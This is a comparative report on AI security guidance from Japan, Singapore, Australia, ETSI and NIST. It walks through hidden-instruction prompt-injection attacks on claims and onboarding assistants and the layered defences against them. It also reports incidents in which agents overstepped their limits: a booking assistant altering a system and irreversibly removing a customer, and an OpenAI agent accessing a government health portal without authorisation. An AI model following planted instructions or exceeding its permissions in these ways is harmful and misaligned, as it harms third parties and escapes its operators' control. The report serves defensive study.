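| Train the model to resist | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthen the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the user's prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check outside data | Provider | | Yes | |
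| Check the output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limit permissions | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

An empty cell does not mean the measure is useless. In the annex, for instance, MIC recommends limiting output length as a defence against denial of service.

Extraction needs a different defence. Some models can show the probability they assigned to each possible next word. After "today is", for example, a model might give "fine weather" 80%, "fierce heat" 15% and "a typhoon" 5%. An attacker can learn much more about the model from these numbers than from its answer alone, and can use many of them to build a copy. Providers can hide the numbers, round them or add random noise, and limit how many requests a user may send.

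Both roles also need ordinary security, including audit logs, restricted access for developers and checks on where components come from. Providers should examine the security of any model they build on, using its maker's disclosures and, if they can, their own tests.

### One attack, layer by layer

MIC doesn't expect any single measure to be enough, and recommends combining them. The claims assistant shows how the layers could work together.

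A fraudster emails a claim to the insurer. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to look up every customer and add their details to a web link in its answer. If an employee's browser then loads the link, the details go to the fraudster's server.

The employee asks the assistant to summarise the email. The check on the user's prompt finds nothing wrong, because this request is innocent.

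The check on outside data is the first real chance to stop the attack. A blocklist containing "all users" would catch a crude version, but the fraudster can write "everyone we insure" instead. A guardrail model might detect that both phrases mean the same thing, but it can make mistakes and takes time to run. MIC recommends using both methods because they have different weaknesses.

If the email gets through, it reaches the main model labelled as external data. The system prompt tells the model to use labelled text for reference and never to follow instructions in it. The provider can add a trust rating, which would be low for an email from a stranger. The model is more likely to obey these rules if the developer has trained it to give priority to the system prompt.

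The model may still follow the fraudster's instructions and write a database query for all customers. The provider can restrict queries to certain values, such as a single claim number, and reject the rest. The database's own permissions provide further protection. If the orchestrator can only read data, the fraudster can't delete or change anything. Row-level security, a setting that controls which records each user can see, limits the results to the claims that this employee handles.

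Some customers' details might still end up in the answer, so the output check looks for names, email addresses and postal addresses and can block the answer. As a last resort, the browser can require the employee's permission before it contacts an unknown server, and an alert employee will refuse.

These layers are less independent than they look. The training, the system prompt and the labels all rely on the same model following the right text, and a guardrail model may fail on the same wording as the main model, so one cleverly written email could defeat all four. The permissions don't share this weakness, because the database enforces them whatever the model does. In Singapore, Wong had warned owners not to rely on a system prompt as a security control. MIC's approach is compatible with that warning as long as the provider treats the system prompt as an additional measure.

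Permissions have limits too. If the employee may see every customer's record, so may an assistant acting for that employee. The output check would then matter more, but a strict filter would block legitimate answers because a normal claim summary contains names and addresses.

MIC also analyses two typical systems, both built on a model from an outside supplier. One is an in-house chatbot that answers questions from company documents. The main danger is that an employee uses it to reach documents meant for others. The provider can tag each document by department and rank and check the tags against the employee's account, or give each group its own document store. These controls would also solve the problem of Wong's intern, whose innocent request for a sample report could have exposed confidential figures.

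The other is a public chatbot that draws on public websites. Outsiders might overload it, extract its system prompt or plant instructions on a page it reads. MIC leaves permissions out of the main measures here, presumably because the chatbot has no confidential documents to protect.

### The consultation

MIC received 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals. It published almost every comment with a reply, so anyone who reads Japanese can see which arguments succeeded. Singapore's agency had reported that feedback improved its text but gave no examples.

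MIC's list of comments and replies shows that most of the changes were small and technical. The consultancy PwC pointed out that other programs on the same computer can often read environment variables, a common place to store passwords, so MIC added that a key management system is preferable. Fujitsu and Salesforce asked for a warning that attackers can poison the documents a chatbot looks up as well as its training data, and MIC added one in a footnote. Cisco wanted providers to test their defences continuously. MIC added that red-teaming is important for confirming that defences work, but did not require testing. The consumer group NACS wanted systems to ask users to confirm risky actions, while an individual warned that people who see too many such requests stop reading them. MIC kept the measure and told providers to consider how much the action could affect the user.

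*Submission of Comments on the MIC's Draft "Guidelines on Technical Measures for Ensuring AI Security"* (2026), from the business federation Japan Association of New Economy, made broader requests, calling for periodic revision in close cooperation with industry and for early advice on agents. MIC replied that it would watch new threats and respond "as necessary", but it set no date. A regular schedule would not have been unusual, since MIC and METI review the AI Guidelines for Business every year.

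The association also objected to the statement that checking the reliability of training data "may be important in some cases", and wanted MIC to call the check indispensable. MIC refused because the need depends on a system's purpose. That is defensible for a firm that rents a model and never trains it, but the guideline would have been clearer if MIC had made the check indispensable for anyone who trains one. The association also worried that strict guardrails would block the metaphors used in advertising, and that full logs would make employees feel watched. MIC noted the first concern and answered the second by pointing to a footnote that allows decisions about whether to keep logs, and who may read them, to vary with the system.

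Cisco made the strongest case against leaving out agents. The ministry names them as a source of new threats in its introduction, and Cisco argued that the ministry's diagram of an orchestrator connected to outside tools already contains the basic parts of an agent. MIC repeated that agents were developing too fast for it to settle on their threats and defences. When Fujitsu made a similar point about orchestrators, MIC gave a fuller answer, saying that an orchestrator follows a predefined plan while an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. The distinction is real, but many of the same controls, especially the limits on permissions, would be useful for both. MIC could have said so without claiming to have a complete list of threats to agents.

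More than a dozen comments came from people worried about illustrators who use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to add faint noise to their pictures, which disrupts AI models trained on them. The commenters feared that companies would call this data poisoning and treat the artists as attackers. MIC replied that it was describing attacks in general and not ruling on whether any particular act was one, so the artists did not get the exemption they wanted. An attack can be hard to define by its technique alone, since an artist protecting a picture and a saboteur may alter an image in much the same way.

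Several commenters asked how much weight the voluntary guideline carries. NACS called for minimum measures that every developer and provider must take, and for stricter ones in government, medicine and finance. MIC said it would consider this in future policy. Toshiba asked about a passage on trade secrets, which Japanese law protects only if a company manages them as secrets. MIC confirmed that following the guideline can help a company show that it did so, but is neither required nor sufficient.

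Respondents to the consultation also raised the difference between attacks on AI and attacks made with it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, urged the government to promote AI as a defence against faster attacks, and the Japan Association of New Economy asked MIC to discuss the two kinds separately. MIC limited its guideline to attacks on AI. Project YATA-Shield, the government programme of May 2026, addresses attacks made with AI, which could target even a bank that uses no AI.

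### Scattered advice, clearer roles

Foreign companies can read the attack catalogue in English, but not MIC's defences. An engineer in Sydney could follow a machine translation of the annex well enough, but there is no official English wording that a Japanese customer and a foreign supplier can both cite in a contract. Even an official translation can differ from the original. Kitahama Partners found that the provisional English version of the AI Guidelines for Business includes acting "without human intervention" in its definition of "physical AI", meaning robots and similar machines. That condition is absent from the Japanese definition the firm cites. A supplier relying on the English might wrongly conclude that a robot that waits for human approval is outside the definition.

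Japan's advice comes from several bodies. MIC's overview of related documents lists the AI Guidelines for Business, two guides from the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Digital Agency's rules for government procurement. One commenter found the overview hard to follow and asked for a diagram, but MIC replied that the relationships between the documents were not suited to one. MIC and the institute also use different terms. The institute's "model poisoning" means altering a model or its training program, while MIC's "attacks through the introduction of a tampered model" are those in which the attacker supplies the altered model to a victim. When two commenters asked about the difference, MIC explained it in its replies but not in the guideline.

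The documents also change at different times. MIC's guideline refers to version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and METI replaced four days later. The new version defines AI agents and describes their risks, but the technical guideline still excludes agents, so it gives providers no matching defences.

The best feature of the Japanese approach is that it divides responsibilities by role. A provider that rents a model can see that retraining is the developer's job, while checks, labels and permissions are the provider's. It can also ask the developer precise questions, such as whether the model has been trained to prioritise the system prompt over outside text. In Singapore, the system owner has to work out these responsibilities alone.

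The roles do not determine who is to blame when an attack succeeds, and MIC states that it does not intend to decide this. Amazon Web Services complained that the draft put too much responsibility on developers and providers, and wanted a model that shared it with users. MIC still addressed the guideline only to developers and providers, so the insurer in the example has to rely on the more general AI Guidelines for Business. Hirota Kaihatsu, a software company, argued that a small provider that builds only the interface to someone else's model has almost no way to tell whether a sentence is malicious. MIC told both companies that each organisation should choose reasonable measures for its own circumstances.

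## October 2025 to November 2026: guidance for AI agents

Singapore published draft advice on AI agents on 22 October 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cyber security, announced it at a conference, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners* (2025). Japan's communications ministry left agents out of its guideline of March 2026 because it thought the technology was changing too fast. Singapore issued the final version of its advice on 17 June 2026 as *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to the Guidelines and Companion Guide. By then Australia, the United States and three other countries had issued joint advice on agents.

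### From a manipulated answer to a manipulated action

If an insurer's assistant only summarises claims, an instruction hidden in a claimant's email might make it describe a false claim as genuine, but an employee still reads the summary and may notice. If the insurer then lets the assistant approve payments, the same instruction can make it send money to a fraudster before anyone has read anything. The model has the same flaw in both cases, but the damage is greater in the second because the assistant has a tool, meaning a connection through which it can act in another system.

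Each step an agent takes also depends on earlier ones. The agent reads a document, makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and adjusts the plan, so one planted sentence can influence every later step. If the agent saves notes for future tasks, the sentence may still affect its work weeks later.

An AI agent has three layers of risk. It is software, so attackers can break into its servers or steal its passwords. It contains a language model, so they can use prompt injection. It also plans and acts, so they can use its permissions to harm its owner. The Guidelines and Companion Guide already deal with the first two, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore designed the Addendum to be read alongside them.

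In a discussion paper with the research organisation FAR.AI, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore argues that conventional controls are necessary for agents but not sufficient. For example, the insurer's payment system checks that whoever requests a payment has logged in and has permission to pay claims. The agent meets both conditions, so a request that a fraudster has induced it to make passes the same checks as a legitimate one.

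The Addendum's two main concerns are *rogue actions*, such as that payment, and *disclosure of sensitive data*. They often occur together, because an agent usually has to act, such as by sending an email or opening a web link, before the data can reach an outsider. An owner who limits what the agent can send therefore reduces both risks.

### Choosing controls by capability and autonomy

The Cyber Security Agency wants owners to assess an agent by its capabilities. Two companies may rent the same language model, but if one lets it search a product catalogue and the other lets it change customer records, they need different protection. A bank choosing controls this way might reason as follows:

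| What the agent can do | What an attacker could make of it | A control that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read web pages or email | A way to plant instructions | Treat the text as data and filter it |
| Search customer records | Access to other people's details | Limit each search to the customer concerned |
| Send messages | A way to get secrets out | Approved recipients and fixed templates |
| Change records or move money | Fraud or sabotage | Approval by a person, and a way to reverse the change |
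| Run program code | Nearly anything the computer allows | An isolated machine with no passwords on it |

This method partly answers the Japanese ministry's objection. New agent products appear constantly, but running code, reading, searching and sending are much the same capabilities in each. An owner can start the assessment from these capabilities without waiting for a settled list of threats. The owner can also tell when to repeat it, since connecting a new tool gives the agent a new capability even if the model has not changed.

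An owner who works down a list of capabilities one by one could miss the risks of combining them. Reading email is fairly safe if the agent can't reach anything confidential, as is searching customer records if no stranger can influence the search. But if an agent can do both and also send messages, a stranger could email it instructions to look up a customer and send the details to an outsider.

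The Addendum also grades autonomy in levels from 0 to 3. A bank that wants help opening accounts, for example, could use a model at any of these levels. At level 0, the model would answer a single question, such as what name appears on a passport. At level 1, it would follow a fixed series of steps. At level 2, it might decide at set points whether to ask for another document. At level 3, it would receive the goal "open accounts for suitable applicants" and choose its own steps and tools.

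More freedom makes the agent better at handling unusual applications but harder for the bank to secure. If the steps are fixed, the bank can list every route from an applicant's documents to an account and protect each one, but if the agent chooses its own steps, the bank has to assume that anything the agent reads could influence any tool it can use. A system with little autonomy can still be unsafe. For example, a fixed program that pays every claim the model marks "genuine" could lose a lot of money.

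### Taint tracing in client onboarding

*Taint tracing* means following untrusted data through a workflow and treating everything it reaches as untrusted. It covers combinations of capabilities that a list of individual capabilities can miss. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where attackers could exploit a weakness. Its three examples are an app development and coding assistant, a fraud detector and an automated system for taking on new clients.

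A simple version of the client system might belong to a bank that accepts business customers online. The bank begins with whatever comes from outside and works forwards:

| Step | Is the result trusted? | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The applicant uploads a passport and a letter describing the business | No, because a stranger supplied both | Scan the files for malware |
| 2. A model extracts the applicant's name, address and type of business | No, because the model read the stranger's text | Compare the details with official registers |
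| 3. The agent searches a sanctions list for the name | Only if the name is right | Search for the name in the official register |
| 4. The model writes a risk summary | No, because it draws on the letter | Have an employee read the original documents |
| 5. The agent opens the account and emails the applicant | This is an action, so the untrusted data must not control it | Require an employee's approval and use a fixed email template |

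Suppose the letter includes a line in white text stating that the applicant has passed all checks and is low risk, and the model repeats this in the risk summary. Because the bank's own system wrote the summary, it looks like an internal document, and an employee might trust it more than the letter. Taint tracing prevents that mistake because the summary stays untrusted no matter which system produced it.

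Step 3 is less obvious because the sanctions list comes from a government and nobody has tampered with it. But if the letter has caused the model to extract a slightly different name, the search will correctly find no match for that name, and the bank will record a clean result.

The bank can't open an account without trusting something. A check can restore trust, but only in what it tests. If a program accepts a date of birth only as eight digits, the field can no longer carry an instruction to the next model. The date may still be false, and the bank needs an official record to find that out. Employee approval has a similar limit. An employee who sees only the agent's summary is approving the attacker's version of events, so the employee in step 4 has to read the originals.

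The method can also mark too much as untrusted. Once a language model has read the letter, everything it writes is suspect. If a single agent handles the whole application, the method will mark every step after the first as untrusted, which is correct but does little to help the bank decide where to put the checks.

The bank gets a more useful map by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the letter, has no tools and can only fill in a short form with fixed choices, such as "restaurant" or "shop". The second has access to the bank's records but receives only the form. The hidden line therefore can't reach the second model, although a dishonest applicant can still lie about running a restaurant. This setup is less flexible, because an employee has to handle any business that fits none of the choices.

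### When the vendor hides the workflow

The bank can draw this map only if it knows what happens inside the system. Many organisations subscribe to an agent that runs on the vendor's computers, and the Cyber Security Agency admits that customers of hosted software often can't see enough of its workings to trace untrusted data. The vendor may not reveal how many models it uses, which of them read the uploads or what data the system keeps from one customer to the next.

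A customer in that position can still trace what data enters and leaves the product. It can treat the whole product as one untrusted step and list what outsiders can put into it and what the product can do with the customer's accounts. If the product can receive email from outsiders and make payments, the customer should assume that an email can trigger a payment. The customer can then limit the permissions of the agent's account and keep the final approval in its own software. It can also ask the vendor where outside text goes, and treat a vague answer as a reason to connect fewer systems.

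This protects the customer's own systems better than the data it gives the vendor. A customer cannot see whether documents it uploaded have leaked to the vendor's other clients, so for that risk it depends on the vendor's contract and reputation, as the small firms in Australia's January guidance do.

### The consultation

The consultation ran until 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) on 30 December. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, submitted its *Request for Comment Response* (2025) the next day. It strongly supported the decision to write an addendum based on risk and the system's lifecycle, and welcomed the focus on capabilities.

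All of those features are in the final version, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore describes as a way to assess risks by capability, with controls for each stage of development. Singapore therefore adopted in June substantially the same approach that CrowdStrike had praised in December. When the agency published the final text, it thanked its partners in industry, government and other countries, but did not say which passages it had changed or at whose request.

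### Careful adoption: the joint guidance of May 2026

Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries released the other main text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May 2026, between Singapore's draft and final versions. The NSA and CISA were among the co-authors, but neither Singapore nor Japan took part. According to CISA (2026), organisations are increasingly building agents into "mission-critical environments".

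The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). This is a wider group than Singapore's system owners. A&O Shearman highlights risks including flaws that an agent inherits from its language model, more places where an attacker can get in, and reduced accountability. Accountability is reduced because an agent may take dozens of steps under an employee's name, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which of them the employee wanted.

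The agencies also address risks from an agent's own behaviour, which NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page on the document lists alongside threats and vulnerabilities. Most of the earlier guidance treats security and safety separately, which is hard to do for agents because the same permissions determine how much damage an agent can cause, whether or not an attacker is involved.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For example, a company could stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads instead of having an agent write it.

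A&O Shearman describe the advice as progressive deployment, in which an organisation starts with lower-risk tasks. That is more permissive than the sentence about low-risk tasks "only", under which a bank should not use an agent to vet clients however well the trial goes. Under progressive deployment, the bank can move on to riskier tasks once it has gained experience.

Singapore's examples are hard to reconcile with the Five Eyes agencies' advice to limit agents to non-sensitive tasks. Client onboarding involves identity documents, and fraud detection involves people's financial records. The Singapore agency explains how to secure such systems, whereas the Five Eyes guidance, read literally, advises against building them. Both texts advise owners to fit agents into their existing security arrangements and restrict what agents can reach. A company that operates in Sydney and Singapore could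 follow both texts for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but would have to choose between them for client onboarding.

The Five Eyes position is cautious, which is an advantage because prompt injection has no complete remedy. An organisation can't lose data through an agent that never had access to it. But the position depends on people recognising low-risk tasks in advance, which a case from August suggests is difficult. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could book earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

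Few people would have considered booking a gym class a high-risk or sensitive task. Nobody attacked the assistant, and the person who lost a place had no connection to it. The Directorate cites the case as an example of the misaligned goals and unintended behaviour that the joint guidance describes. The case also supports Singapore's method, because the problem came from what the agent was able to change. An owner who examined the assistant's capabilities would have asked whether it could alter other people's bookings.

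### The agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian Signals Directorate had already issued a notice about agents on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face. The Directorate (2026) advised organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own, log their actions and have a way to stop them. It also suggested live monitoring with alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and referred readers to the joint guidance.

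At that time, an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system, and the government did not know. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June and reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. It targeted a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government body that runs the service, had not deployed the agent or asked for its help. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

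Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 23 September. *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (CNA, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files, and calls the intrusion possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, although the portal contained private information.

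The delay was in some ways as serious as the intrusion. Smalley and Greig report that, according to Albanese, officials learned of the intrusion almost three months after it happened. Unless its own monitoring had detected the intrusion, Services Australia could not check during those months what the agent had opened or close the route it had used. OpenAI apologised in its post of 28 September and acknowledged that it should have responded better. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on officials' emails and texts, reports delays on the government's side as well. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further case.

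The intrusion is hard to classify under the earlier guidance. For Services Australia it was an ordinary security incident, in which an outside agent accessed files without authorisation. It was closer to a safety failure for OpenAI, because no person is known to have told the agent to break in. OpenAI calls it "a new kind of cyber incident" and proposes working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional".

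The incident also shows the limits of advice to organisations that use agents. Services Australia could have followed every recommendation in the May guidance and still been a victim, because the agent belonged to another organisation. Ordinary security measures would have helped it, namely strict access rules for non-public files and monitoring for unusual visitors. Only OpenAI could have limited the agent itself. The Australian guidance of 12 November on AI testing environments is for organisations in OpenAI's position, at least when they are testing a model's hacking abilities.

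One incident during a developer's internal work is poor evidence of how often the agents that companies buy will behave this way. But the agent was researching public statistics, a task most managers would have ranked among the least risky. As with the gym booking, the risk was hard to predict from the task. Limiting which websites the agent could reach and what it could do there would have been a better safeguard than judging the work harmless.

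### Coding assistants and personal agents

After the Addendum, Singapore issued advice on two kinds of agent already in wide use. It published a handbook on coding assistants on 15 October 2026 and a joint advisory on personal agents on 6 November.

A coding assistant was already among the Addendum's example systems, and its risks show why the subject needed more space. The assistant reads a lot of text written by strangers, including software libraries, their documentation and bug reports from the public. It can often also run commands on the programmer's computer, which may hold the passwords for a company's live systems. Someone could file a bug report with a hidden instruction to copy those passwords to an outside server. A programmer who asked the assistant to fix that bug would have no reason to suspect anything.

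The tracing used for the bank's documents also marks the bug report as untrusted, along with the assistant's plan and any code it writes after reading the report. The company can run the assistant on an isolated machine that holds no live passwords, restrict the servers it can contact, and have a programmer review the code before it goes into the product. Review can also catch insecure code that the assistant writes when nobody has attacked it. But review becomes less reliable as the assistant gets faster, because a programmer who receives thousands of lines a day will be tempted to approve them unread.

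Personal agents are harder for an organisation to control because they work for one person, through that person's own email, calendar and accounts, and the person may install one without asking anybody. People can set up OpenClaw, the agent that MITRE studied, themselves. If an employee connects such an agent to a work account, it can read whatever the employee can read, and it will not be in the inventory of AI systems that Singapore's Guidelines recommend keeping.

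The earlier Singaporean texts assume a system owner who can assess risks, choose controls and monitor logs. Someone who wants an agent to help with email has no security team and will not map the workflow. They have only a few practical controls. They can connect only the accounts the task needs, leave out bank and work accounts, and keep the setting that requires confirmation before the agent sends, buys or deletes anything. An employer can also decide which outside applications may connect to work accounts.

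## Threats and controls compared with Europe and the United States

A bank in Singapore or Sydney may rent its AI from an American company and have customers in Europe, so it has to read more than its own government's advice. Europe now has a standard written as requirements, so an assessor can check compliance with it more easily than with the three countries' guidance. The United States has a very thorough account of attacks on AI systems, but its lists of controls were still unfinished in late 2026.

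### Where the European and American documents stand

| Document | Latest version | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | January 2025 | Final, voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223, based on the UK Code | December 2025 | Final, voluntary European Standard |
| NIST attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | March 2025 | Final, with a draft successor open for comment |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
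| NIST control overlays for AI | January 2026 | One partial outline |

The British government intended its Code to become the basis of an international standard, and Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide partly for that purpose. In April 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) published the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, which has thirteen principles across five phases of a system's life. The specification became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December after a three-month approval procedure.

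ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides the thirteen principles into 72 provisions. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. By a count of the text, 49 provisions contain "shall", including those on keeping an inventory, testing a system before release and logging what users do. The other 23 contain only recommendations. One of these covers analysing the logs, so a company can conform to the standard without doing so.

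The standard's "shall" requirements bind only companies that claim to meet it or have promised to in a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Estonia adopted it on 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation.

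The American documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so security teams in different countries can refer to the same attack in incident reports. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits but, by design, does not cover how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system in view of these attacks.

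NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. Comments close on 18 December.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence and resistance to attacks made with AI. Singapore's agency and Japan's communications ministry leave the last of these out of their guidelines. The preliminary draft sets out all three subjects side by side, and NIST asked readers whether that was useful. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", and at least one more draft has to follow.

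The control overlays are further behind. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and developers' own security. As of 20 October 2026, the page had only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

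"Super Intelligence" in these titles means ordinary AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use the new term, and NIST renamed its projects but left older publications unchanged.

### Which threats each text covers

In the table below, "named" means a text mentions an attack or defines it in a line, "explained" means it describes how the attack works, and "controls" means it gives measures against the attack. The national columns combine each country's publications, including the joint ones that Australia signed. Some marks are matters of judgment, especially where a general measure also helps against a particular attack. The table leaves out the Profile and the overlays because NIST has not finished them.

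| Threat | Singapore | Australia | Japan | ETSI standard | NIST taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Controls | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Controls | Explained, controls |
| Evasion | Controls | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Controls | Explained, controls |
| Extraction of the model | Named | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Controls | Explained, controls |
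| Privacy attacks on training data | Named | Explained, controls | Explained | Controls | Explained, controls |
| Prompt injection | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Named | Explained, controls |
| Supply-chain compromise | Controls | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Controls | Explained, controls |
| Misuse of agents | Explained, controls | Explained, controls | Explained | Absent | Explained |
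| Theft of model weights | Controls | Explained, controls | Left to ordinary security | Controls | Named |

The ETSI standard gives prompt injection little coverage. It mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, and none of its 72 provisions names it. The provision on threat modelling gives as examples data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers). All three concern training data, which a company that rents a chatbot has never handled.

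ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and defines such an attack as a crafted input that makes a model produce errors or unintended outcomes. That definition covers both planted instructions and distorted pictures, so one assessor could insist on a prompt injection test while another accepted a test using a few distorted pictures. Companies that use Sotiropoulos's British implementation guide are less likely to overlook prompt injection, because the guide lists it among the common threats, along with "excessive agency", meaning a system that can act beyond its intended scope.

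No company could meet a literal duty to withstand these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes bad answers rarer without eliminating them therefore leaves the model open to such prompts. Other researchers have shown that no detector built on a model can catch every forbidden output. ETSI also accepts, in a later provision, that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems after controls are in place. "Withstand" presumably means something like "withstand reasonably well", but ETSI does not specify how well.

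Singapore and Australia are ahead of both Europe and the United States in their guidance on AI agents. The ETSI standard has no provision written for agents, and the 2025 NIST taxonomy gives them about half a page and describes the research as early-stage. NIST's new draft should reduce that gap. ETSI does require developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each permission. That requirement helps with agents, although ETSI probably wrote it for simpler systems.

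Weight theft gets little coverage for a different reason. NIST's taxonomy and the Japan AI Safety Institute's catalogue mostly leave the theft of files to ordinary security. That is a sensible limit for a catalogue of attacks, but an owner who worked only from the catalogue might defend a model against attacks made through queries and leave the file exposed. ETSI covers the subject in one sentence, requiring "proportionate" protection where weights could be confidential. The deployment guidance that the NSA published with Australia's cyber security centre and other partners is much more useful to anyone with weights to protect, because it includes hardware modules and two-person access.

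The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes how researchers queried large commercial models to work out their internal dimensions and essentially the whole of one layer, which is far from a complete copy. Japan's communications ministry advises providers to hide the probabilities a model assigns to each word and to limit the number of requests. The NIST taxonomy includes similar measures but warns that determined, well-funded attackers can get round query limits, so these measures mainly make copying more expensive.

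### How the controls differ

#### Whom they address

ETSI assigns most of its provisions to developers, system operators or data custodians. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, and a *system operator* puts one into use or maintains it. One company can be both, as a bank that builds a chatbot on a rented model probably is. Singapore's "system owner" has much the same responsibilities as these two roles combined, while Japan's guidance divides them among developers, providers and business users.

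The *data custodian*, who controls permission to use the data and maintains its integrity, has no direct counterpart in the Singaporean or Japanese texts. At a bank, this could be the department that runs the document store. ETSI requires the custodian to ensure that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, and recommends that developers check that the system includes the custodian's controls. Someone who knows what is in the bank's documents therefore has a say before a chatbot can read them. In one provision, ETSI also requires end users, including consumers, to protect sensitive data, though it is hard to see how customers who have never heard of the standard could comply.

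Australia's guidance has no single set of roles because each publication is written for different readers. A bank might need the data guidance, the supply-chain guidance and the advice on agents, and would have to work out where they overlap.

#### How specific they are

Singapore's agency says that owners "may wish to" log inputs. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, but does not specify how long to keep the logs or what each entry should contain. The NSA only recommends logging, but its guidance is more detailed, listing inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. An engineer would find the NSA's list more useful, while a customer negotiating with a supplier would prefer ETSI's requirement.

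Japan's communications ministry gives the most specific guidance on language models. Its annex includes examples of forbidden phrases, labels for outside data and restrictions on database queries. ETSI's standard requires "checks and sanitisation" for data and inputs but does not describe any check. Omitting this detail keeps the standard short and means it will go out of date more slowly. The implementation guide can give the examples instead, as Singapore's Companion Guide does for its Guidelines.

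#### Whether anyone can test compliance

ETSI has gone furthest towards testing, with a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing systems against the standard. Some provisions are easy to check, such as whether a developer has published a vulnerability disclosure policy or released hashes for its model files. Others only require the company to go through a process. An assessor can confirm that a bank has analysed the threats to its chatbot, but will find it harder to judge whether the bank missed an important one. The duty to withstand attacks concerns a result, for which assessors have no agreed pass mark.

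A pass mark would be hard to set. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current tests can underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck would find, and that results often cannot be compared because research teams make different assumptions. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their inventors had not considered. A test result therefore covers only the attacks known at the time, and a system that passes could later fail without having changed.

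The guidance from Singapore, Australia and Japan sets no pass-or-fail criteria. NIST's taxonomy doesn't either, since it only describes attacks and defences. The overlays could eventually provide such criteria in the United States, because SP 800-53 is already a catalogue of individual controls, but there is too little text so far to judge.

#### Disposal and models from other companies

Singapore and ETSI both treat the end of a system's life as a separate stage. Singapore's agency wants owners to dispose of data and models properly. ETSI requires companies that retire a system to involve the data custodian and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". That provision does not mention deleting the model itself. Because a retired model can also reveal training data, a careful company would follow Singapore's wording.

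Australia's advice on disposal is spread over several publications, which cover erasing drives and what happens to a customer's data when a contract ends. The main measures in the Japanese technical guideline are for systems in use. The NIST taxonomy covers the related problem of removing one person's records from a model that stays in service. Retraining without the records is more reliable but takes a lot of computation. Other methods need less computation because they adjust the existing model, but researchers have recovered supposedly removed data from some models treated this way. A bank that promises to delete a former customer's data should therefore be wary of training a model on it.

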